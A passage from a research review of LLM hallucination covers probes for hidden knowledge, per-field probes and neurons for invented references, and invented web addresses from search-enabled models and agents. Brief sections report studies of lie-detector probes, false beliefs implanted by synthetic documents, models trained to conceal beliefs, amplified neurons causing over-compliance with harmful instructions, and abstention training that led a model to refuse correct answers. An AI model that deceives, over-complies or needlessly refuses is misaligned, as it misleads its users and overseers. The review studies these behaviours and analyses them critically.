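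One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them put the right answer first in only three pairs, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". The researchers also asked the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability of "True" put the right answer first in five pairs. The probe did so in all eight.

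The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models and added the right answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

Ranking candidate answers to a single question controls for the fame of the subject, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising which questions are easy. But the fame of the candidates still varies, and a probe might rank a well-known author above an obscure one.

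In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it. A preference for probable answers cannot explain this, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts must be very improbable. Some of these successes may be luck, especially where the model gave only a few different wrong answers. Adding a wrong answer that the model had also never produced would show how often the probe ranks such an answer first by luck.

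These models probably do have hidden knowledge, but using it would not fix most of their errors. Their ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the researchers made sure the right answer was among the samples.

The comparison may also favour the probe a little, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions, whereas the model had no special training in judging answers. Obeso and colleagues' result suggests that training the model this way would not close the gap, although they tested such training on a different task.

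### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is using stored knowledge, and much less whether its answer is true. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland, its hidden states should differ from those behind a correct answer about Barack Obama. But if the model says that Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real and strong association between Obama and Chicago. The same association would help it answer correctly that he studied there.

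To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, an online database. They then blocked the models' attention to the person's name, which a model normally needs to retrieve a fact, and measured how much the probabilities of possible answers changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

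The table shows how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | AUC, unassociated errors | AUC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
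| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, separate unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the best probe does. Much of a probe's success on a mixed set of questions could therefore come from detecting whether a person is famous. Page views do not help identify associated errors, and the best probe is much weaker on them.

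Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers is inevitable, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. But they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which had played no part in the sorting. This again affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, and unassociated errors much less. The figure of 0.69 is still above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states contain some information about truth.

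Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern by sorting questions according to the answers a model gave over 30 attempts. A probe's AUCs were 0.84 to 0.90 across four models for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Probes and repeated questioning may therefore miss many of the same errors.

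Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most-viewed people. If references behave like these facts, an invented paper should be easiest to detect with a probe when the model has learned little about the named author, and hardest when the reference combines familiar names and titles. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy, which named a famous paper from his field, looks like an associated error, as does GPT-4.1's blend of two Goodfellow papers.

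The same difference affects attempts to teach models to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions with such errors.

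These results may not contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared several answers to one question, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared answers about different people. A probe might fail to flag "Chicago" as the wrong birthplace for Obama when given only that answer, yet still score "Honolulu" above "Chicago". Comparing the probe's scores for the right answer and each associated error would test this directly.

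### Truth, confidence, familiarity and wording

A high AUC on true and false details can come from at least four things: the truth of the detail, the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject, or the wording. Separating them requires tests in which they don't vary together.

Wording is the easiest thing to vary when testing a probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained probes, including a version of Azaria and Mitchell's, on original statements and applied them to altered versions. It concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. A probe for references could fail in the same way if it were trained on one citation style and applied to another.

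In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the models' answers. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. A probe that does well only when the prompts differ may be detecting differences between the prompts rather than between the answers.

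Researchers can also separate truth from what a model has learned by training it on false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on various false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, using 40,000 artificial documents to support each claim. When tested with linear probes, many of the implanted claims resembled genuine knowledge, but claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, remained distinguishable.

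A probe may therefore detect what the model has learned to treat as true, at least for plausible claims. If so, it would not distinguish an incorrect reference that appears in many papers from a correct one. This is a weakness if the probe is meant to find errors, but we would expect it if the probe detects recall.

| What the probe might read | Control | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Alter the statements, or keep the question template or prompt the same | *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*; Cheang and colleagues; von Klinski and colleagues |
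| Confidence | Compare with token probabilities | Orgad and colleagues; Obeso and colleagues; Gekhman and colleagues; Cheang and colleagues |
| Familiarity of the subject | Rank answers to the same question, or compare with page views | Gekhman and colleagues; Cheang and colleagues |
| Learned belief | Implant false claims | Slocum and colleagues |

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks detect invented details better than linear probes. But a more flexible classifier can also make better use of clues about fame and wording, so a better score alone does not show whether a probe is separating recalled from composed details or relying on those clues.

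Lucky guesses would be the most direct test of whether a probe detects recall. If a model guesses between two years, about half its answers will be right. A probe that detects correctness should score these lucky guesses like other correct answers, while a probe that detects recall should score them like wrong guesses. Training a probe on true and false labels makes it harder to tell which of the two it detects, because lucky guesses and recalled details get the same label.

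### Larger models

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of commercial models, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open models. Orgad et al., Gekhman et al. and Cheang et al. used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Obeso et al. used models with up to 70 billion.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) covers a much wider range of models, 31 open ones with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but it studies lying instead of invention. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors, including two probes, worked better on more capable models. The probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that they did not state. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

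Invented references may not be easier to detect in larger models, even if lies are. When a model lies about a page number, its hidden states can reflect the conflict with the correct number it has stored, but a model that composes a page number may have no stored number to conflict with.

Larger models may be harder to check with such probes. They store some information about more authors and papers, so fewer of their errors should involve completely unfamiliar subjects, and more should come from real but misleading associations. If so, the same kind of probe would have a lower AUC on the strongest models of late 2026 than on small models.

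## Do errors in authors, titles and DOIs share one internal signal?

Most probes don't distinguish between kinds of invented detail, so they can't show whether a wrong author and a wrong DOI produce the same internal signal in a model. Chen and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by training a separate probe for each field of a reference.

Nine open models first wrote references from memory on 50 computer-science topics. Each prompt requested 5, 10 or 15 references in one of eight citation styles, for a total of 12,000 references per model and 108,000 overall. The models returned every reference as five labelled fields: title, authors, venue, year and DOI.

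Software then looked for each reference in OpenAlex, by DOI if there was one and otherwise by title, and marked each field right or wrong. OpenAlex may lack a work or list only its preprint, so GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for every reference that the software had not fully confirmed. Its labels replaced the software's if the evidence was clear. Two experts checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

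### Accuracy by field

The table shows the percentage of fields that were right when the models had to list 15 references.

| Model | Title | DOI | Venue | Year | Authors | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2 | 53.5 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 32.5 | 17.7 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, post-trained | 34.4 | 20.2 | 25.9 | 33.8 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
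| Moonlight-16B | 31.2 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 27.8 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 33.6 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 22.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 10.9 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 35.8 | 18.8 | 29.2 | 36.5 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Authors were the least accurate field for every model and every list length. The last two models are versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek retrained to reason at length, and they mostly did worse than the ordinary versions. The 32B version scored 35 points lower on DOIs but no lower on authors.

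Post-training made little difference to Qwen3-30B, whereas Naboulsi found far more fabrication in post-trained models. Chen and colleagues' prompts required both versions to give references, so their study could not detect a difference in how readily the models cite.

Citation style had no measurable effect. For every field, error rates differed by less than four percentage points between any two styles. But the fixed five-field format removes most of what distinguishes one style from another, so the test provides little evidence about references in ordinary text.

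Position in the list mattered more. The first two references were clearly more accurate than the rest. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy levelled off from the third, but the averages for some models don't fit that pattern. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 57.1% of titles right in lists of 5, 42.1% in lists of 10 and 32.5% in lists of 15. If accuracy depended only on position, it would be 57% for the first five references, 27% for the next five and 13% for the last five. Either this model's accuracy kept falling further down the list, or asking for a longer list lowered it from the start. Models probably list the best-known works first, which would explain at least part of the decline.

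### Why author lists fail most

This result seems to conflict with Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalls first authors at fairly low citation counts, but Chen and colleagues used a much stricter test. They gave the whole author list a single label, whereas Niimi scored co-authors separately. A model that gets each name right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get a list of four right 41% of the time and a list of eight right 17% of the time.

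In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls along the author list. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5%. Last authors, who are often the senior researchers, were not named correctly any more often.

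The models also got the number of authors wrong. For papers with a single author, they listed 2.5 names on average, so a model can name the right author and still get the list wrong by adding others.

Errors in author names also varied with citation counts. For each paper, Zhong and colleagues combined the real and generated names and calculated the share that appeared in only one list. This error rate was above 98% for all three models on papers with at most two citations. On the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt did not allow the models to abstain, so these rates may overstate how often they would give wrong names if they could.

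### How a DOI can be right when the title is wrong

Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, so at least 13% of its references had a correct DOI and a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised an unusually large number of identifiers. This would be surprising, since most DOIs appear in fewer places than their titles.

The way the references were marked may explain it better. Chen and colleagues don't state what made a DOI count as right. If it only had to exist in OpenAlex, a guessed DOI would often pass in a range where many DOIs are registered. The software would then compare the title and authors with those of an unrelated work and mark them wrong, even if the model had recalled them correctly. The web search should have caught some of these cases, but the researchers don't report how many field labels it changed.

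arXiv DOIs would benefit most from such a rule, because nearly every number in their range belongs to a paper. A model that favoured them could score well on DOIs without recalling many. Some of the other mismatches may be near misses, in which the model gave the right DOI with a slightly wrong title. Without knowing how often the "right" DOIs open the cited work, I would not treat 53.5% as a measure of recall.

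### A probe for each field

Chen and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-32B. After the model had written its references, they marked the start and end of each field, fed the text back to the model and recorded the hidden states of each field's tokens. They then trained linear probes at each layer to tell right fields from wrong ones. The training and test sets covered different topics, so clues specific to one topic would not help.

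The probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, which is close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

The high scores within a field may depend heavily on wording. The probes already worked well in layers 2 to 4 of 64, where a hidden state mostly reflects the token itself and the text just before it. The year probe's AUC peaked at 0.830 in layer 2 and fell to 0.790 by layer 62. It could have scored this well largely by learning that some years are right more often than others. A DOI probe could do the same with publishers' prefixes.

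A classifier can score this high from text alone. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports an AUC of 0.876 for a text-only classifier on other references. Chen and colleagues did not train a text-only classifier on their own data, so we can't tell how much the hidden states add beyond the text.

The author probe gives the best sign that the middle layers make right and wrong author lists easier to tell apart. Its AUC rose from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46. It may have helped that the title came before the authors, so the hidden states of the author tokens could reflect whether the names fitted the title.

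Models can judge whether an author list fits a paper even when they can't produce the names. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the right author list from four. For papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. It still scored 53% when each wrong list differed from the right one by a single name, usually a real collaborator of the first author.

### Does poor transfer mean separate signals?

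The references themselves suggest that the errors share a cause. If Qwen2.5-32B's errors in the five fields were independent, it would get all five right in only 0.4% of references, but it got all five right in 8.0%. Some of this difference probably comes from the marking, because a lookup that finds the wrong work causes several fields to be marked wrong at once. Some also comes from differences in difficulty between topics. The rest presumably reflects how well the model learned each work.

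A probe trained on one field can fail on another even if the two fields share a signal. Suppose a probe's scores for right and wrong author lists differ by two standard deviations on average, which gives an AUC of about 0.92 if the scores are normally distributed. Suppose also that half of this gap comes from a signal that titles share. On titles, the shared signal still separates right from wrong by one of the original standard deviations, but the probe also reacts to the ways title words differ from names. If these differences spread the scores five times as widely, the gap shrinks to 0.2 standard deviations and the AUC falls to about 0.56.

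Chen and colleagues' result therefore supports training a separate detector for each field to find errors in Qwen2.5-32B's references. It does not rule out a shared signal. Researchers could look for one by predicting all five labels from the same token, such as the last one in the reference, so that differences between names, digits and title words no longer matter.

Even the practical conclusion depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields.

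Zhong and colleagues found a good candidate for a common signal, present before the model writes any names. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the question in Qwen3-32B and a newer version of Mistral-Small. A linear model predicted the logarithm of a paper's citation count from these states, explaining 62% of the variation for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. The wording of the title alone explained 13%. Papers that looked more familiar by this measure had modestly fewer wrong authors. For Qwen, the error rate was 99% in the least familiar tenth and 84% in the most familiar.

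They also steered Qwen away from the average hidden state of papers it attributed correctly. On 50 such papers, this raised the error rate from 10% to 70%, while random directions of the same length raised it to between 30% and 48%. Steering the other way did not help the model recall authors it had got wrong.

A model's familiarity with a paper should affect the venue and DOI it gives as well as the authors. But Zhong and colleagues asked only about authors, and Chen and colleagues tested only text that was already complete. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model could have one general signal of how well it knows a paper and still show an error differently in a name than in a DOI.

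### Measuring single neurons

Chen and colleagues next looked for individual neurons linked to errors in each field. A neuron here is one unit of a layer's feed-forward network. It has an activation a, which depends on the text, and a fixed vector w. It adds a times w to the network's output, y. The measure they used, CETT, compares the size of this contribution with the size of the whole output:

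CETT = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and a vector of length 2, and the output has length 50, its CETT is 0.02. The measure ignores direction, so two neurons that cancel each other out can both score highly.

CETT, or "cumulative errors of tail truncation", comes from research on running models with less computation. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a measure of how much of a network's output is lost when a program skips the weakest neurons. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered performance by only about 1%.

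In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to individual neurons. They asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions a model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier on the CETT values, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they call H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of the total.

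Across six models, classifiers based on H-neurons classified new trivia answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the H-neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance. These tests did not measure whether the neurons cause factual errors.

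Later studies disagree about how well such classifiers transfer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, got AUCs of 0.63 to 0.87 when they trained classifiers on one of three sets of factual questions and tested them on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used six tasks that were more varied, including legal questions and finding flaws in code, and a version of CETT that does not divide by the output. Their average AUC fell from 0.783 on the same task to 0.563 on a different one. A change of task can therefore reduce AUC to near chance, even without a change of bibliographic field.

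Chen and colleagues selected neurons more carefully than Gao and colleagues did. For each field, they averaged each neuron's CETT over the field's tokens and trained a sparse classifier 20 times, each time on a random half of the data. They kept the neurons that had positive weights and appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This left 224 of Qwen2.5-32B's 1,769,472 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. No neuron met these criteria when they shuffled the labels.

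Two thirds of the DOI neurons are in the first 22 layers, while 60% of the author neurons are in the middle layers. This fits with separate signals, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many neurons the sets share, which would be more direct evidence.

A selected neuron may also stand in for a larger group. In Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 H-neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier did not select. Repeated sampling guards against unstable choices, but it can't show that the chosen neurons matter more than others that behave almost identically.

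### What scaling the neurons did

To test whether the neurons cause errors, Chen and colleagues multiplied their activations by a constant while Qwen2.5-32B wrote new references. A factor of 0 switches a neuron off and a factor of 4 amplifies it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each field when they changed that field's neurons. The last column shows the accuracy when they switched off random neurons instead.

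| Field | Unchanged | Switched off | Amplified fourfold | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Switching off the neurons raised accuracy by about six points for titles and authors, made almost no difference for DOIs, and lowered accuracy for years and venues.

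Each condition covered only about 100 references, from ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt. The percentages for authors match 17 correct lists out of 97 before the change and 23 after it, a gain of six. If we treat the references as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 17. The interval for titles is about the same.

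Chen and colleagues also compared their neurons with the random ones, using a one-sided rank test on the five fields, and obtained p = 0.062. They left out venue because it was a tie. With the four remaining pairs, the test cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level however large the effect. Keeping venue in the test would have given the same p-value.

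The random neurons are a strange control because switching them off lowered title accuracy by 16 points, although even 224 neurons are only one in 7,900. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, scaling random neurons had almost no effect. Across the five fields, accuracy averaged 8.6 points higher with Chen and colleagues' chosen neurons switched off than with random ones switched off, but only 1.0 point higher than in the unchanged model. Most of the 8.6-point difference therefore comes from the harm done by switching off random neurons.

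Amplification had much larger effects, and accuracy fell in all five fields (p = 0.031, the lowest possible value for five pairs). But Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so general disruption could explain some of the drop. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. The effect was therefore not selective for titles, but it does not show that the fields share neurons, because the title determines which work the other fields should describe.

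Two other attempts to reduce errors by switching off such neurons have failed. In Cavus and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant change in three models. Both studies chose their H-neurons by simpler methods, and neither tested references.

If each field had its own error neurons, switching off a field's own set should improve that field most. This happened for titles and, by half a point, for authors. But year accuracy was highest with the title neurons off, and venue and DOI accuracy were highest with the year neurons off. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold, which should have made references worse, raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same level as switching off the author neurons. Changes of this size may be noise. Running each condition on all 50 topics and eight styles would give 2,000 references and, if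 they were independent, a margin of error of about 2.5 points, small enough to detect a real gain of six points.

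## Why models with search still invent web addresses

A model that can search the web can copy the right address from its search results instead of recalling it. The software runs the model's query and adds the results, usually as titles, addresses and passages, to the text the model is processing.

In many systems, a model with search still writes each address one token at a time. It can use attention to copy each token from the search results, but its weights also make tokens that fit the site's usual address pattern more likely, and next-token prediction does not guarantee that the two match. Even if a model copies each token of a 20-token address correctly 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, about one address in ten will be wrong.

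A model with search usually decides whether to use it, and when it doesn't search, it has no retrieved address to copy. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 140 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. Even after searching, a model can write a sentence from memory and then generate an address to go with it.

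Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, can also introduce errors when they copy an address. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare these agents to a game of telephone. One model may summarise pages, another turn the summaries into notes and a third write the report, so the address must be copied correctly at each step.

### Dead links and addresses that never existed

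*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often such addresses fail, using answers to 100 research questions that another team had collected in 2025. The paper reports 53,090 addresses from ten systems, but its table for those ten adds up to 23,269. The larger number apparently covers all 23 systems in the collection, 13 of which the paper excluded.

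Rao and colleagues' software requested each address and counted it as dead if the request failed or returned any error except code 403, which often means that a site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, so the link has gone stale. If there was no copy, the researchers called the address hallucinated.

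| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead, archived copy | Dead, no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
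| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o Search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent invented them less often than six of the eight models with ordinary search. It is more informative to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro in the two modes. It invented 4.8% of its addresses with ordinary search and 13.3% as an agent, and as an agent it gave 113 addresses per question.

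To explain Gemini's result, Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend patterns from several retrieved pages into a plausible new address. OpenAI's agent may do better because its software restricts it to pages it has visited. Both ideas are hypotheses, because outsiders cannot see how either system works.

The four GPT models in the table produced about 109 dead addresses between them, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues see this as a sign that these models did not take their addresses from real search results. That may be true of the dead addresses, but more than 90% of all the addresses worked. If the search tool returned only pages that were still online, a model could copy most of its addresses correctly and every dead one would still be an invention. A technical fault could also explain why the archive had no copies. For example, if the software added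 a tracking code to each address, the archive might have the page but not under that exact address.

The second part of the study covers 168,021 web addresses collected while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered expert questions in 32 fields. Of these, 8.2% were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. According to the paper's appendix, the addresses came from the lists of pages that the search tools returned, not from the models' answers. They are therefore weak evidence about invented addresses, but they show that search results contain many dead links.

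### How far to trust the archive

The archive test can miss inventions. A made-up address may happen to match a real page, or the site may redirect it to the home page. Some sites return a "not found" page with a success code, and if the archive saved that page, an invented address will look like a stale one.

The test can also count real pages as invented, because the archive has never saved many of them. The 3% to 13% is better read as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, although Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. They do so partly because they left out addresses with unclear responses. That omission probably excluded few invented addresses, since 89% of the 600 unclear addresses they opened in a real browser were live or merely blocked.

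Amani and colleagues' data can be used to check the test. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with records of what each search returned. Of the addresses that ChatGPT cited, 159,580 were in its search results and 8,930 were not. The researchers ran a similar archive test on both groups of addresses, counting an address as dead only if the site reported that the page did not exist.

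The test labelled 2.0% of the addresses from search results as hallucinated, and 1.0% of the others. ChatGPT cannot have invented an address that its search tool supplied, so most of that 2.0% is presumably real pages the archive missed. Among dead addresses, 55% of those from search results and 56% of the others had no archived copy. The test therefore could not separate retrieved addresses from generated ones in these conversations.

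Gaps in the archive could therefore account for all the addresses in the earlier table that look invented by the two Claude models and OpenAI Deep Research, since only 35% to 38% of their dead addresses had no archived copy. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 72%. If the archive had missed Gemini's dead pages as often as ChatGPT's, about 6.5 of the 13.3 percentage points would come from real pages, and roughly 7% of its addresses would still look invented. This correction is crude because the archive covers some sites much better than others.

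### Results for newer models

An address that was not in the search results may have come from the user or from a link on a page the model opened, rather than from the model's memory. ChatGPT cited 8,930 such addresses, and 89% of them worked. Most of the common ones led to Wikipedia, where the address follows from the article's title. Of ChatGPT's 168,510 citations, only 87 were both absent from the search results and labelled hallucinated.

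The share of citations from outside the search results has fallen in OpenAI's newer models, though it is still higher in smaller models. It fell from 7.3% for GPT-4o to 1.5% for GPT-5 and 0.1% for GPT-5.2, and from 11.2% for GPT-4o mini to 8.4% for GPT-5 mini.

Amani and colleagues also tested three models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3 cited 11,730 addresses in total. The archive test labelled 128 of them hallucinated, but 127 of those were in the search results, so only one, from Grok-4.3, was probably invented.

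Part of the difference from Rao and colleagues' rates may come from how the two teams collected addresses. Rao and colleagues extracted every web address from the text of the answers. Amani and colleagues used the citations each platform recorded, which may omit addresses a model typed as ordinary text.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined research reports written by agents built on 14 models. The links worked for 100% of GPT-5.4's citations, 97.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 94.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The study counted blocked pages as failures and did not separate dead links from invented ones. Neither study includes the strongest models of autumn 2026.

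When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, more than 92% of links still worked. But the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the attached claim fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

### Reading and recalling inside the model

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal signs that a model is citing the wrong source. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote reports based on up to 15 documents and cited them by number. A larger Llama model labelled a citation hallucinated if the cited document did not support the sentence. The errors were therefore usually wrong choices among real documents, not invented addresses.

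Dassen and colleagues treat attention, which adds the vector a to a token's hidden state, as the part that reads the documents, and the feed-forward network, which adds m, as the part that recalls stored knowledge. They computed four scores at the digit of each citation:

- Contextual alignment is the similarity between the digit's final hidden state and those of the document tokens, weighted by how much attention each token receives.
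- Attention sink usage is the share of attention that goes to the very first token of the input, which the researchers link to combining information.
- Parametric force is ‖m‖, the length of the feed-forward vector.
- Pathway alignment is a·m / (‖a‖‖m‖). It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

The best classifiers based on these scores had an AUC of 0.715 for the 3B model and 0.737 for the 8B model, compared with 0.638 and 0.670 for perplexity alone. For the 8B model, the classifier flagged 69% of the wrong citations. Only a third of the citations it flagged were wrong, but that is still better than the 19% expected from flagging at random.

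Correct citations tended to have more parametric force in both models. Dassen and colleagues argue that stored knowledge can help a model confirm what it reads, whereas earlier work blamed errors on relying too much on stored knowledge. But the result is a correlation, and familiar topics could produce both stronger feed-forward activity and better citations.

Pathway alignment was higher for correct citations than for incorrect ones in the 3B model, but lower in the 8B model. Dassen and colleagues suggest that attention and the feed-forward network reinforce each other in the smaller model but contribute different information in the larger one.

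The evidence for this is thin. The reversal appeared with only one of three types of classifier, though that was the most accurate. With the other two, alignment was higher for correct citations in both models. The researchers also used all of the 3B model's components but only the most predictive quarter of the 8B model's. They summarized each score in whichever way best predicted errors, such as an average or a trend across layers, so the two results may not describe the same quantity. These differences in method could explain the reversal just as well as the difference in model size.

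*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced what makes Llama 3.1 8B attach a citation and found that it relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. The model could therefore cite a document about the right person even if the document does not support the claim.

### Copying, checking and abstaining

Software can catch an invented address by comparing it with the search results, without access to the model's hidden states. A better design has the model write a source number instead of an address, and the software replaces the number with the address from the search results. The software can easily reject a number that matches no result.

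This works only if the software controls the list. Hirsch and colleagues describe three open systems that handle the list differently. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that writes the report can request a numbered list of the addresses verified during the run. MS-Agent labels its notes with codes, which the writing model later has to turn into addresses. A code left in the final report is useless to readers, but it doesn't look like a real link. TrajectoryKit converts numbers to links using the source list at the end of the report. The model writes that list itself, so an invented address could become a link.

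Numbering the retrieved documents also does not stop a model from citing the wrong one. In Dassen and colleagues' data, every document had a number, but 31% of the 3B model's citations and 19% of the 8B model's were wrong. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes using the model's internal signals, rather than the citations it writes, to identify and cite the documents that influenced each part of an answer.

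That would address a subtler problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, describes how a model can write a sentence from memory and then find a page that supports it. Rao and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that this applies to as many as 57% of citations.

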